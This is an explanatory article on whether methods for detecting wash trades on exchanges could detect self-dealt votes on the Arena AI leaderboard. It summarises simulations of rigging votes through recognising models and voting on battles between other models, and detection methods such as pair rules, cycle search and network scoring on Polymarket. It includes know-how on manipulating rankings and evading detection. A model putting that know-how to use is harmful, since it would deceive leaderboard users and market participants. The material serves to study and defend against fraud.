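# Can the methods that detect wash trading detect self-dealt votes on AI leaderboards?

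## What are self-dealt votes and wash trades, and why compare them?

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one. A statistical model turns millions of these votes into a ranking. The project began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 and has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. It is now the largest leaderboard of its type. Anyone can vote, so a developer that wants its model to rank higher than it would earn can vote for the model or get other people to.

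Financial exchanges have long dealt with wash trading, a fraud that looks much like self-dealt voting. In a wash trade, a trader in effect buys from himself, so the market records a trade that no second party wanted. Regulators, exchanges and academics have developed statistical methods for detecting wash trades. Nobody appears to have published a trial of those methods on leaderboard votes, so the case for or against using them has to start from how votes and trades work.

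### From prompt to vote

The votes come from Arena's Battle Mode. Arena's *How It Works* explains that the user types a prompt, the site sends it to two models, and both answers appear without the models' names. Each such comparison is called a battle. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the user can send follow-up prompts to the same two models before voting. After the vote, the site reveals both names and draws a new pair for the next prompt.

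Only votes that users cast while the models' names are hidden count toward the official rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Users can also compare two models they choose or chat with a single one, but neither affects the leaderboard.

Hiding the models' names prevents favouritism only if voters cannot work out which model wrote which answer. Working this out before voting is called de-anonymisation. A voter can probe the models with follow-up prompts, then learn from the names revealed after each vote whether the guess was right. A developer presumably knows its own model's habits better than any outsider does. Arena takes the danger seriously enough to list a paper on attacks against leaderboards among its own research.

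A dishonest voter also can't ask for a particular model in Battle Mode, and so has to keep starting battles until the target model (the model whose rank they want to change) appears. In its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena commits to including at least one publicly available model in every battle and to pairing two public models in at least 20% of battles. Public models typically have equal chances of selection, but Arena may raise the odds for new models and those near the top. That would shorten the wait for the models that people would probably most want to promote.

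Developers can also enter unreleased models under codenames, and may test several variants. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant unless the developer withdraws it first, and reports the results to the developer privately. Arena also requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a public model, though it typically gathers more.

### From votes to ratings

Arena computes its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for experiments that compare things in pairs. Each AI model receives a single number, its rating $R$. The gap between two ratings fixes the probability that a voter prefers one model to the other:

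$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess ratings. Predictions depend only on the gap between two models' ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them.

Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on its text leaderboard on 22 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth with 1,501. With a 26-point lead, the first model's expected win rate against the tenth is 1/(1 + 10^(−26/400)), or about 0.537, so voters should prefer it in roughly 54 of 100 battles. The leader should beat the second model, which is 7 points behind, in about 51 of 100 battles, and Granite 4.1 8B, a small model much further down with 1,305 points, in about 78 of 100.

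These percentages are calculated from Arena's published ratings; Arena doesn't publish the percentages itself. Arena also extends the rating model to adjust for the style of an answer, so actual preference rates may differ somewhat. Still, the ratings at the top of the table are very close. The models in fifth and tenth place are 6 points apart, so a voter is almost equally likely to prefer either one.

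The ratings are the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. With these ratings, each model's total wins equal the total that the formula predicts across all its battles. (Arena weights the battles to offset uneven sampling, which changes the sums but not the principle.) If a model gains an extra win, its rating must rise until the two totals match again. A win over an equally rated opponent adds 0.5 more than the formula predicted, while a win over an opponent rated 222 points lower adds only about 0.22 more, because the formula already predicted about 0.78 of a win.

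Extra votes also affect a model's rating more when it has few genuine ones. If each recorded vote concerns two listed models, the average model on the text leaderboard has been in about 43,000 battles, while a new one may have been in little more than 1,000. After 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents whose ratings are already settled, sampling noise alone gives a rating a standard error of about 11 points, which is more than the gap between first and second place. Calculating how many fabricated votes a given climb would take is a separate step, but the rating formula doesn't take into account who cast a vote or why, so a fabricated win counts as much as an honest one.

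### Self-dealt votes

A self-dealt vote is a vote that a party with a stake in the target model casts or arranges without regard to the quality of the answers. An engineer who recognises her employer's model has a stake in it, but her vote is not self-dealt if she chooses the answer she finds better, whether it came from that model or its rival.

In the clearest case, a developer's staff vote for its model whenever they recognise it, or the developer runs bots that do the same. One organisation then controls all these votes, even if they come from many accounts or internet addresses.

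A developer could instead hire voters, directly or through a contractor. These would be real people with their own devices and habits, and perhaps no connection to the developer apart from a payment. Their votes would still be self-dealt, because the developer arranged them and the voters were following instructions.

A fan's votes are not self-dealt if nobody with a stake prompted them. Someone who likes a company's products may learn to recognise its model's manner and vote for it out of loyalty. These votes may distort the ranking as much as a hired voter's would, but they are sincere, even though the leaderboard was not meant to measure this kind of support. The distinction is hard to apply when looking for fraud, because a loyal fan and a hired voter could leave identical records.

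Some cases are borderline. A company that asks its followers to visit Arena and vote for its new model has arranged votes, and any cast for the model regardless of the answers are self-dealt. The company does nothing wrong if it only invites people to try the model and judge for themselves. Self-dealt votes can also be cast in battles between two other models, where a developer could vote against whichever one is ranked closer to its own. These examples don't imply that any particular developer has done this.

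### Wash trades

The *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets in the United States, defines wash trading as entering into transactions, or purporting to, "to give the appearance that purchases and sales have been made" without taking on market risk or changing the trader's market position. US law prohibits wash trading, which is also called round trip trading.

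Suppose one person owns two accounts on a futures exchange, A and B. Account A sells 100 contracts to account B at $50, and a few minutes later B sells 100 contracts back to A at the same price. The exchange has now recorded a volume of 200 contracts, and anyone watching the market sees two sizeable deals. Yet both accounts are back where they started, minus any fees. Their owner was never exposed to a change in price, because any loss in one account between the trades would have been matched by an equal gain in the other.

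Each of these trades is a self-counterparty match, meaning that the buyer and seller are the same account or have the same hidden owner. Together, the two trades form a round trip, which returns every participant to its starting position.

CME Group, which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and several other American exchanges, bans wash trading under its Rule 534. The rule covers orders whose purpose is to "avoid taking a bona fide market position exposed to market risk". Under *Wash Trades Prohibited* (2020), a CME Group notice to its members, a violation requires two elements, which the company's short training lesson *Wash Trades* calls result and intent. The result is a purchase and a sale of the same instrument, at the same or a similar price, for accounts that share an owner. Two accounts can qualify even if their owners overlap only in part. The exchange can infer intent from evidence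 that the parties arranged the trades beforehand, or that they structured their orders in a way they should have known would make them cancel out.

The second element is there because people can produce wash results innocently. A large firm may employ many traders who buy and sell for the same company account, and two of them will occasionally trade with each other by chance. CME Group does not treat that as a wash trade if each acted independently, in good faith and without knowledge of the other's order. It is also generally lenient with a trader who accidentally trades against his own order, provided this stays incidental. It sets no numerical limit on "incidental", and judges the frequency against the trader's other activity and the market as a whole.

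A trader can make a wash trade even when the other party is an outsider. CME Group calls it an indirect wash trade when a trader sells to an outsider and buys back at about the same price, intending to cancel the risk. Trades among members of a group may also qualify if they come in short, concentrated bursts.

Some wash trades have a purpose other than inflating trading volume. FX News Group's *CME Group suspends trader from access to trading floor* describes a trader in euro–pound futures whose orders, according to the charges, repeatedly matched opposing orders that he and his wife had entered for commonly owned accounts between December 2021 and April 2022. The alleged aim was to move positions between the accounts and avoid margin calls, which are demands for more collateral. The comparison with leaderboards concerns wash trades that are meant to inflate volume. Heavy volume makes an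 asset look popular, and it sometimes earns traders money directly, because some exchanges reward members for reaching volume targets. CME Group warns that it looks harder at trades between related accounts in such schemes.

### What a rank is worth

Developers use high ranks as advertising. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena positions when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena reports tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

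In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) on HedgeCo.Net. Arena earns its income by selling detailed evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks. The Next Web reported that by June these sales were running at $100 million a year. These sums measure Arena's value and are only indirect evidence of what first place is worth to the developer that holds it, but they suggest that many investors and customers care about the results.

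They include gamblers on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. Some of these contracts have depended on Arena. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* reproduces the terms of one, which was to pay out on the company whose model had the highest text score, without the style adjustment, at noon Eastern Time on 31 January 2026. If two models tied, the company whose name came first in the alphabet would win.

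Terms like these could tempt someone who has never worked for a developer. A bettor might spend $20,000 on 100,000 contracts at 20 cents each. If each contract pays $1 when the chosen company leads, the bettor would receive $100,000. A one-point lead is enough, and it has to last only until somebody checks the table. Because the bettor has a financial stake in the target model, any votes the bettor casts to protect the wager are self-dealt, just as a developer's would be.

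Not all bets on AI offer this opportunity. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from August, describes a contract on the exchange Kalshi about which company will have the best coding model at the end of 2026. Bettors have no vote to misuse because the contract settles on LiveBench, which scores models on a set of programming tasks. LiveBench periodically rewrites the questions so that models cannot simply memorise the answers.

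### The analogy

A trade is evidence of demand because two parties with separate interests agreed to it, and a vote on Arena is evidence of quality because the voter presumably had no reason to prefer one answer except its merits. Wash traders and self-dealing developers both fake this independence by making one party's interest look like the free choice of many, which works only while it stays hidden that one party controls the accounts. Investigators on financial exchanges look for that shared control, or for the traces it leaves in the pattern of trades. Their methods may be worth borrowing because a party faking support on a leaderboard might leave similar traces in the pattern of votes.

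## How many fabricated votes does it take to move a model?

Researchers have estimated how many fabricated votes an attack needs by adding them to Arena's public voting records and recalculating the ratings. In these simulations, a few hundred votes can lift a leading model one place, and a few thousand can lift it several. An attacker would have to go through many more battles than that to cast these votes, because the target model is absent from most battles.

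### Waiting for the target model

For *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's team and used 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users. Their simulated attacker repeatedly starts battles, votes for the target model whenever one of the answers seems to come from it, and otherwise leaves without voting. They recalculated the ratings after every 1,000 battles until the target reached the desired rank. The table gives some of their results, with battles per vote in the last column.

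| Target model | Move | Fabricated votes | Battles | Battles per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 66 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 63 |

Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to start 206,000 battles to cast them, or about 66 per vote. This is roughly the ratio random pairing would produce. If each of the 129 models in the records is equally likely to be picked, a given model appears in 2 of every 129 battles, or about one in 65. At one battle per minute, day and night, the attack would take 143 days.

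The 3,127 fabricated votes are easy to overlook because they make up less than 0.2% of the 1.67 million total. About 900 users would cast as many at the average of 3.5 votes each. The abandoned battles are much harder to hide, since an investigator who can see battles that ended without a vote has about 200,000 more suspicious records to work with. Huang, Nasr and colleagues recommend tracking abandoned battles for this reason.

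LLaMA 13B, which had only 2,443 genuine votes, climbed four places with 381 fabricated ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed about eight times as many to climb as far. An attacker can also push a rival down, and it took 557 votes to move the leader down to second place.

The simulation probably understates what a real attack would require, for two reasons. It left out Arena's defences, which already included bot detection and limits on how fast a user can vote. The reported vote totals also seem to leave out mistaken votes. Huang, Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker wrongly detects the target 5% of the time. Since the target was absent from roughly 203,000 of the 206,000 battles, that should produce at least 10,000 mistaken votes, several times the 3,127 reported. These votes would be spread across many models and have little effect on the ranking, but an investigator could still find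 them in the records.

### Votes between other models

An attacker can also use battles in which the target model doesn't appear to raise its rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.7 million Arena votes to simulate an attacker who votes in every battle and chooses whichever result helps the target most. Across six target models that started at around 92nd place, voting in all of 20,000 battles raised the target by an average of about 10 places. The average gain was about 4 places when the attacker could see which models were in each of the 20,000 battles and voted only when the target appeared.

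The researchers then kept the target out of the new battles. The attacker still moved it up 5 or 6 places by voting on battles between other models.

This works because the Bradley–Terry model fits all the ratings together. Suppose A is the target, B is the rival just above it, and C is a third model. All three have nearly equal ratings, and each pair has met 1,000 times. A dishonest voter now picks C over B. The formula predicted half a win for each, so C has half a win more than predicted and B has half a win fewer. C's rating has to rise by about 0.12 points, and B's has to fall by the same amount, for the predicted wins to match the recorded wins again. A's rating stays the same because one of its past opponents is now rated higher and the other equally lower, but A has gained about 0.12 points on B.

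If the voter had instead picked A over B, A would have gone up and B down, closing the gap by about 0.23 points. A vote against B in a battle without A therefore closes the gap half as much as a win for A over B, and exactly as much as a win for A over C. These values come from applying the rating formula to an invented case, and they hold for any number of models if the ratings are close and the battles are evenly spread.

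Min and colleagues say that a vote on any pair of models can influence the target's rank. This is strictly true, because a chain of past battles links every model to every other, but the size of the effect varies greatly between pairs. In the balanced example, a vote between two models that are both far from A in the table does not change the gap between A and B. Real battles are less evenly spread, so such a vote may have some effect, but most of the benefit must come from votes that lower the models immediately above the target.

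The method did much less at the top of the table, partly because there are fewer models to overtake there. In further tests on well-known models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from fifth to fourth, and GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth place. Min and colleagues refer in their abstract to improving ranks with "only hundreds of new votes", but the smallest attack in their table of results by number of votes uses 5,000. They also count every battle as a vote, so their vote counts are not directly comparable with those of Huang, Nasr and colleagues. Their 20,000 votes correspond to 20,000 battles in the earlier study, in which the attacker would have cast only about 300 votes.

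Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, tested a more selective attack on a newer set of about 140,000 votes. An attacker who voted only for OpenAI's o3 needed 1,618 votes and 45,800 battles to move it from fifth place to first. An attacker who also voted against the three leading models needed 3,066 votes but only 22,200 battles, voting in about one battle in 7 rather than one in 28. The reduction was larger for a move to second place, from 16,800 battles to 2,000.

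A test that looks only for accounts that always favour one model would therefore miss part of this attack, because many of the votes go to models the attacker has no stake in. The same model loses in each of those votes.

### Larger leaderboards

In the most recent of these simulations, *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied how the attack scales with the leaderboard. They used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and allowed the attacker up to 10,000 extra votes. One version of the attack recalculated the ratings for each possible vote and chose the best option. It raised models by up to 20 places and moved 23 of the 55 by more than 10. A simpler version voted for the target if it appeared and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. It raised models by up to 15 places but worked better at the top of the table, where it moved 15 models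 into the top five, compared with 8 for the version that required more computation.

A fairly large share of the models could move up two or three places with fewer than 2,000 fabricated votes, or under 2% of the total. The best predictor of how far a model could climb was the number of models less than 50 points above it. Where ratings are close together, a small change moves a model past several others. Arena's current leaders are close together, with 26 points between first place and tenth.

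Fleisig and colleagues varied the data from a quarter of its original size to double, keeping the fabricated share at about 10%. The gain in rank stayed much the same, so the number of fabricated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of genuine ones. If the 2% figure held for the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, a climb of two or three places would take up to 185,000 fabricated votes, but that leaderboard is much larger than the datasets the researchers tested. They expect their figures to apply more directly to Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, which have around 100,000 votes.

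The leaderboard's total vote count can also make manipulation look harder than it is, because a fabricated vote has more effect on a model with few genuine votes. Suppose the second model on the text leaderboard, 7 points behind the first, had been in 43,000 battles, the average for a model, and had won half of them against equally strong opponents. By the rating formula, about 880 extra wins would add 7 points. At one vote for the model every 66 battles, those wins would take about 58,000 battles, though the current odds of meeting a particular model may be different.

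A new model with 1,000 battles would need only about 20 extra wins to gain the same 7 points. That gain is smaller than the standard error of such a model's rating, so nobody could tell those 20 votes from luck by looking at the rating. These are rough calculations, and wins over weaker opponents would count for less. But they suggest that a leaderboard is easiest to cheat in the weeks after a model's launch, when a high rank is also most useful for publicity.

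### Recognising the models

All these attacks depend on de-anonymisation, which the simulations mostly assume works. Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested it on 22 models and exceeded 95% accuracy for most of those they examined closely, at a cost of at most $440. They expect developers to do even better with their own models.

Cho and Kim tested a method for recognising models that resemble each other more closely. On questions from Arena users, it was right 91% of the time for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test, it was right 96% of the time for GPT-5. The computing cost about $1.14 per target model, on top of the cost of collecting answers. When they restricted the alternatives to models with similar ratings, accuracy fell to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but was 95% or above for the other two.

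In Cho and Kim's test, however, one of the two answers always came from the target, so random guessing would have been right half the time. On Arena the target is usually absent, and an attacker also has to recognise when it is. Even a small error rate therefore produces many false detections, as with the 10,000 misplaced votes above.

Recognising every model is harder than recognising one chosen in advance. Min and colleagues reached about 79% accuracy across 25 models. The simpler methods that Fleisig and colleagues tried were right more than 80% of the time for most models with public weights, but only 40% to 50% of the time for proprietary ones, where guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

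Attackers who sometimes misidentify models need more votes but can still succeed, so a leaderboard can't rely on anonymity alone. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues lowered the attacker's assumed accuracy from 100% to 90%, the number of battles needed to lift a low-ranked model by 50 places rose from 80,000 to 100,000. When Min and colleagues hid the models' identities in half of all battles, their two methods still raised a model by 4 and 6 places, compared with 8 when they hid a tenth.

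### How small a harmful change can be

An attacker on the live site can't choose which battles they get. Two other groups of researchers studied how few votes would be enough to move a model if someone could choose exactly which ones to change.

A separate team led by a different Huang examined 57,477 Arena votes in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings to check the result. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, replaced the top model, GPT-4-0125-preview, with another GPT-4 version, GPT-4-1106-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

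In both of the deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these move ratings the most. Nothing suggests that either vote was dishonest. People sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer, so an investigator who threw out every such vote would remove genuine opinions.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the idea in May 2026 to votes that someone adds or reverses. On the same data, they could change the top model by reversing 3 votes, removing 5 or adding 9. (Their search needed 5 removals where the earlier one needed 2. Both methods are approximate, so they can miss the smallest set that would work.)

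The added votes are the closest to fabricated ones. In one version of that test, the researchers chose which models would meet but always gave the win to the one with the higher rating, and nine votes were still enough to move a model. Each of the nine would agree with the existing ranking, so no test that looks for surprising votes would flag any of them.

Arena's voters, however, can't choose which pair of models they judge. The data covers 64 models, which can form 2,016 pairs. If all nine votes had to come from one particular pair, and every pair were equally likely, an attacker would need about 18,000 battles on average to collect them. The tiny percentages in these two papers measure how fragile a ranking is, not how much effort an attack would take.

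These results also describe the worst case. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that up to 30 changes chosen at random barely affected the overall order of the models. They also tried a stricter standard, under which one model counts as overtaking another only if its lead exceeds the statistical uncertainty in both ratings. Meeting it took on average 13 times as many changes. Much of the fragility therefore comes from near-ties, where readers could learn little from the order of the two models anyway. The order still matters to a developer that has lost first place, or to someone betting on which company will be top, even by a single point.

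Some rankings are harder to change. Huang, Shen and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.74%, to change the leader on MT-Bench, a test in which expert judges compared six models on 80 prepared questions. Arena's leaderboards for images, web development and search fell in between, at 0.09%, 0.17% and 0.25%. The researchers suggest that the expert judges and carefully written questions made MT-Bench's ranking more stable. MT-Bench also had fewer models, which may have helped.

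### Known cases

In January 2025, Arena said in a note in the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". Members of Arena's team co-wrote the paper, so the statement comes from people who could see the voting records. But it is nearly two years old and covers only attempts that Arena had noticed, and the same paper was still proposing a way to identify malicious voters.

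Researchers have mostly avoided testing attacks on the live rankings. Huang, Nasr and colleagues, and Min and colleagues, reported the weakness to Arena in August and September 2024 and ran their attacks offline. Wenting Zhao, Alexander Rush and Tanya Goyal did run a small test on the live platform in 2024. Fleisig and colleagues, writing in November 2026, decided against a live test for ethical reasons. They describe what an unscrupulous developer could do, including tactics that need no dishonest votes, such as steering the choice of prompts or entering extra models, though they don't accuse any developer of having done it.

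They do cite documented cases from politics. Bradley–Terry ratings have much in common with the Borda count, an election method in which voters rank all the candidates and each earns points by position. Supporters of one candidate can hurt the main rival by ranking a third candidate above that rival, even if they think the third is worse. This is the same tactic as voting for C over B to help A. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some of its elections, and the political scientist Benjamin Reilly found that voters there had used the tactic successfully.

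## How do exchanges find a trader who is dealing with himself?

An exchange that knows who owns each account can check whether the same person owns both accounts in a trade. The check fails if the owner has opened accounts in other people's names, or if the exchange never asked for names. Investigators then have to infer common ownership from the trades. The simplest methods look for one or two accounts trading back and forth. The strongest method scores every account by how it trades and with whom.

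Most of the tests described here use exchanges that record trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows which accounts traded but not who owns them. Ordinary exchanges rarely publish even the account numbers. Much of the evidence comes from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade Yes and No shares on each question, and a share pays $1 if its answer is right. They trade through blockchain accounts called wallets, and one person can open many. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, note that Polymarket did not verify its users' identities or charge them for trading.

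### Matching the buyer with the seller

The most direct test is whether the buyer and the seller are the same account. Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, examined trading from 2017 to 2020 on two exchanges for digital tokens, IDEX and EtherDelta. They found 58,791 such self-trades on EtherDelta, 84% of the wash trades they identified there. On IDEX they found 28,193, or 13% of the wash trades they identified.

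An exchange can refuse to match an account with itself, and many traditional exchanges do. Polymarket has done so since April 2023. Anyone with a second account can get around the block, so the next step is to look for pairs of accounts that trade with each other.

Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, flagged a trade if the same wallet was on both sides, or if the same two wallets traded again in the same market within 128 blocks with the maker and taker roles swapped. The maker is the trader whose order was waiting, and the taker is the one who accepted it. Polymarket's blockchain adds a block about every two seconds, so 128 blocks take a little over four minutes. Dubach ran the rule on 6.4 million trades from February and March 2026 in 600 markets, made up of the 100 with the highest volume and 500 others chosen at random.

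The rule flagged 0.97% of trading in the median market, at least 4.5% in a tenth of the markets, and 22.2% in the worst one.

Dubach calls these figures a lower bound, because the rule misses anyone who uses a third wallet or waits five minutes. But the rule may also flag innocent traders. As Dubach states it, the two trades don't have to be the same size, so it would flag two busy strangers who traded with each other twice in four minutes and happened to swap roles. The figures are a lower bound only if such coincidences are rare.

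### Searching for closed cycles

A trader with three accounts can avoid the pair rule. Suppose account A sells 100 shares to B, B sells them to C, and C sells them back to A. No pair of accounts has reversed a trade, but each account holds as many shares as it did at the start, and the market has recorded a volume of 300 shares. If we draw an arrow from seller to buyer for each trade, the three arrows form a closed cycle.

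Closed-cycle search looks for any set of trades that leaves every participant's position unchanged. This is difficult because a list of $n$ trades has $2^n$ subsets, so 30 trades have more than a billion. Victor and Weintraud point out that an earlier method tested every subset, which is impossible for accounts with thousands of trades. They shortened the search in two steps.

The first step finds strongly connected components, which are groups of accounts where following the arrows can lead from any member to any other. Since a loop can arise by chance, Victor and Weintraud counted how often each group recurred. They recorded the groups, removed one trade from every arrow, and repeated the process until no trades remained. Only groups that appeared at least 100 times went on to the next step.

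The second step takes all of a group's trades in one token within a time window and totals each account's purchases and sales. If the two totals differ by no more than 1% of the average trade size for every account, the program counts the trades as wash trades. Otherwise, it drops the last trade and tries again, so for $n$ trades it checks about $n$ sets instead of $2^n$. Victor and Weintraud used windows of an hour, a day and a week. The 1% margin allows for fees and for traders who vary their amounts slightly to look less suspicious.

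Victor and Weintraud found wash trades worth $159 million on the two exchanges. These made up about 4% of all trades on IDEX and 1.3% on EtherDelta, and most of the structures involved only one or two accounts. They consider the total a lower bound because their settings were strict. Looser settings would have caught more wash trades, but also more short-term speculators who sold a token and happened to buy it back from the same person.

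However, repeated trading with one partner is unusual. The list of open orders on these exchanges didn't show who had placed them, so traders normally couldn't choose a partner. 99% of accounts made no more than about 3.25 trades per partner.

The method works only if the cycle closes. Suppose the owner of A, B and C repeats the scheme, but an outsider, D, buys C's shares before A can.

| Trade | Planned | What happened |
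|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sells 100 to B | A sells 100 to B |
| 2 | B sells 100 to C | B sells 100 to C |
| 3 | C sells 100 to A | C sells 100 to D |

A has now lost 100 shares and D has gained 100. The arrows run from A to D and none lead back, so the search finds no cycle. Because of one outside trade, it misses the first two trades, in which the owner sold shares to himself and created 200 shares of fake volume.

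Sirolly and colleagues found this kind of interception on Polymarket. In November 2024, two wallets named MAY175 and MAY176 passed 7,291 "No" shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. An outsider then took the other side of an order from MAY176, which left both wallets holding shares. A cycle search can still find the 90 earlier trades. The trades provide much less evidence when each wallet takes part in a cycle only once, or when the sequence begins and ends with outsiders.

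In another market, a wallet bought 95 No shares from outsiders at about 98.5 cents each. Sixteen wallets then sold the shares to one another in a chain of 985 trades, and the last one sold them back to outsiders a day later. These trades produced a recorded volume of more than 90,000 shares with less than $100 of capital.

### Scoring wallets by their trading partners

Sirolly and colleagues designed a method that doesn't need a closed cycle. It relies on the fact that a wash trader usually sells what he has just bought, because he needs the money for the next fake trade. Such a sale proves little by itself, since positions that traders opened and later closed account for two-thirds of Polymarket's volume. Some of those traders were taking a profit or cutting a loss, and others were market makers, who offer to buy and sell all day and earn the difference between the two prices. Unlike these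 traders, wash traders deal mainly with other wallets that also keep closing their positions.

Each wallet first receives a score for closing positions. A position counts as closed if a run of trades reduces it by at least 99.5% from the peak it reached since the last closure. A wallet that built up 10,000 shares can therefore keep 50 and still count as having closed. The small allowance catches wallets that leave a few shares behind as a disguise. The initial score of wallet $i$ is

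$$x_i^{(0)} = \sum_m s_i^m \, \mathbf{1}\{Q_i^m > 0\}$$

where $s_i^m$ is the fraction of the wallet's volume that it traded in market $m$, and $Q_i^m$ is the number of times it closed a position there. The term in braces equals 1 if the wallet closed at least once in that market and 0 if it never did. A wallet that did 80% of its trading in markets where it closed a position starts with 0.8. Weighting by volume means that a wash trader can't lower the score much by making small, honest bets in many other markets.

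The method then repeatedly replaces each score with the average of two numbers, the wallet's initial score and the typical score of its partners:

$$x_i^{(k)} = \frac{1}{2}\left(x_i^{(0)} + \sum_j b_{ij}\, x_j^{(k-1)}\right)$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the fraction of wallet $i$'s volume that it traded with wallet $j$, so partners it traded more with count for more. The scores converge to the solution of $x = \frac{1}{2}(x^{(0)} + Bx)$, where $B$ is the matrix of these fractions. They always converge, because each round at least halves the largest error. On Polymarket's full records, convergence took 12 rounds.

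Two invented cases show how the formula separates a wash trader from a market maker. In the first, two wallets trade only with each other and always close their positions. Both start at 1 and stay there, because the average of 1 and 1 is 1.

In the second, a market maker always closes its positions and starts at 1. Its customers trade only with it, some buying Yes and others No, and hold their shares until the question is settled. They start at 0. If $m$ is the market maker's final score and $c$ is each customer's, then

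$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + m)$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $m = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{4}$, so the market maker ends with a score of 2/3 and the customers with 1/3. The market maker started with the same score as the wash traders, and its score fell only because of its partners.

The customers' scores rise by as much as the market maker's falls. Sirolly and colleagues prove more generally that the volume-weighted average score never changes from one round to the next. The updates only redistribute suspicion among traders, concentrating it in groups whose members all close their positions and trade with one another.

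A wash trader can't avoid detection by mixing in a few honest trades. If the two wallets in the first case each did 10% of their volume with outsiders who score 1/3, their scores would fall only to about 0.94 under the same formula.

The scores use a wallet's activity in every market, which protects honest traders. Two strangers may well buy from and sell to each other several times in a market with few participants, but they are unlikely to do so in every market they enter.

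### Setting the threshold

Sirolly and colleagues set a threshold score, $\theta$, separately for each market and treat a wallet that reaches it as a likely wash trader. They flag a trade only if both wallets reach the threshold, so they don't flag a high-scoring wallet's trades with ordinary customers.

To choose $\theta$, they measure how much the suspected wallets trade with everyone else. They call this the spillover:

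$$Y_m(\theta) = 1 - \frac{\text{volume between two suspected wallets}}{\text{volume involving at least one suspected wallet}}$$

A wallet counts as suspected in market $m$ if it and at least one of its trading partners there reach the threshold. If suspected wallets traded 10,000 shares with one another and 200 with outsiders, the spillover is 1 − 10,000/10,200, or about 2%. A low spillover means the threshold has separated a nearly closed group from the rest of the market.

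The method tries thresholds from 0.8 to 0.99 and picks the one with the lowest spillover. Even a closed group will have an occasional trade intercepted, so the method treats all spillovers below 0.1% as equal. It breaks ties by choosing the lowest threshold. If the spillover is above 10% at every threshold, it flags nothing in that market.

The market in which MAY175 and MAY176 traded illustrates the whole procedure. In it, 453 wallets traded on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by between 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points. About 147 of them had an initial score of at least 0.9. After three rounds of updates, about 62 still did, but only five of those had a partner in the market that also scored at least 0.9. The method set the threshold at 0.915, with a spillover of 2.2%, and flagged trades among the same five wallets. Those trades made up 56.8% of the shares traded.

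The exact threshold mattered little there, because the wash traders' scores were very close to 1 and the other high-scoring wallets made few trades. But a threshold of 0.998 was too strict, because it excluded MAY176 from the suspected group and kept its partner MAY175. Trades between the two then counted as trades with an outsider, and the spillover jumped to 98%.

### Wash trading on Polymarket

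Sirolly and colleagues applied the method to every trade on Polymarket's order book from November 2022 to 12 October 2025, a total of 29 billion shares worth $15.5 billion. The method flagged 24.2% of the shares as likely wash trading. About 30% of wallets had at least one flagged trade, and 14% had more than half of their volume flagged.

The weekly share rose from mid-2024 to a peak of nearly 60% in December. It was below 5% from June to late September 2025, then rose to about 20% in early October. Sports markets had the highest share over the whole period, at 45%, followed by elections at 17%, other politics at 12% and cryptocurrency prices at 3%.

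Some traders probably traded with themselves because they expected Polymarket to issue its own digital token and give some to its most active users. Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that it would. It also listed markets by trading volume on its home page, so fake trades could draw attention to a market.

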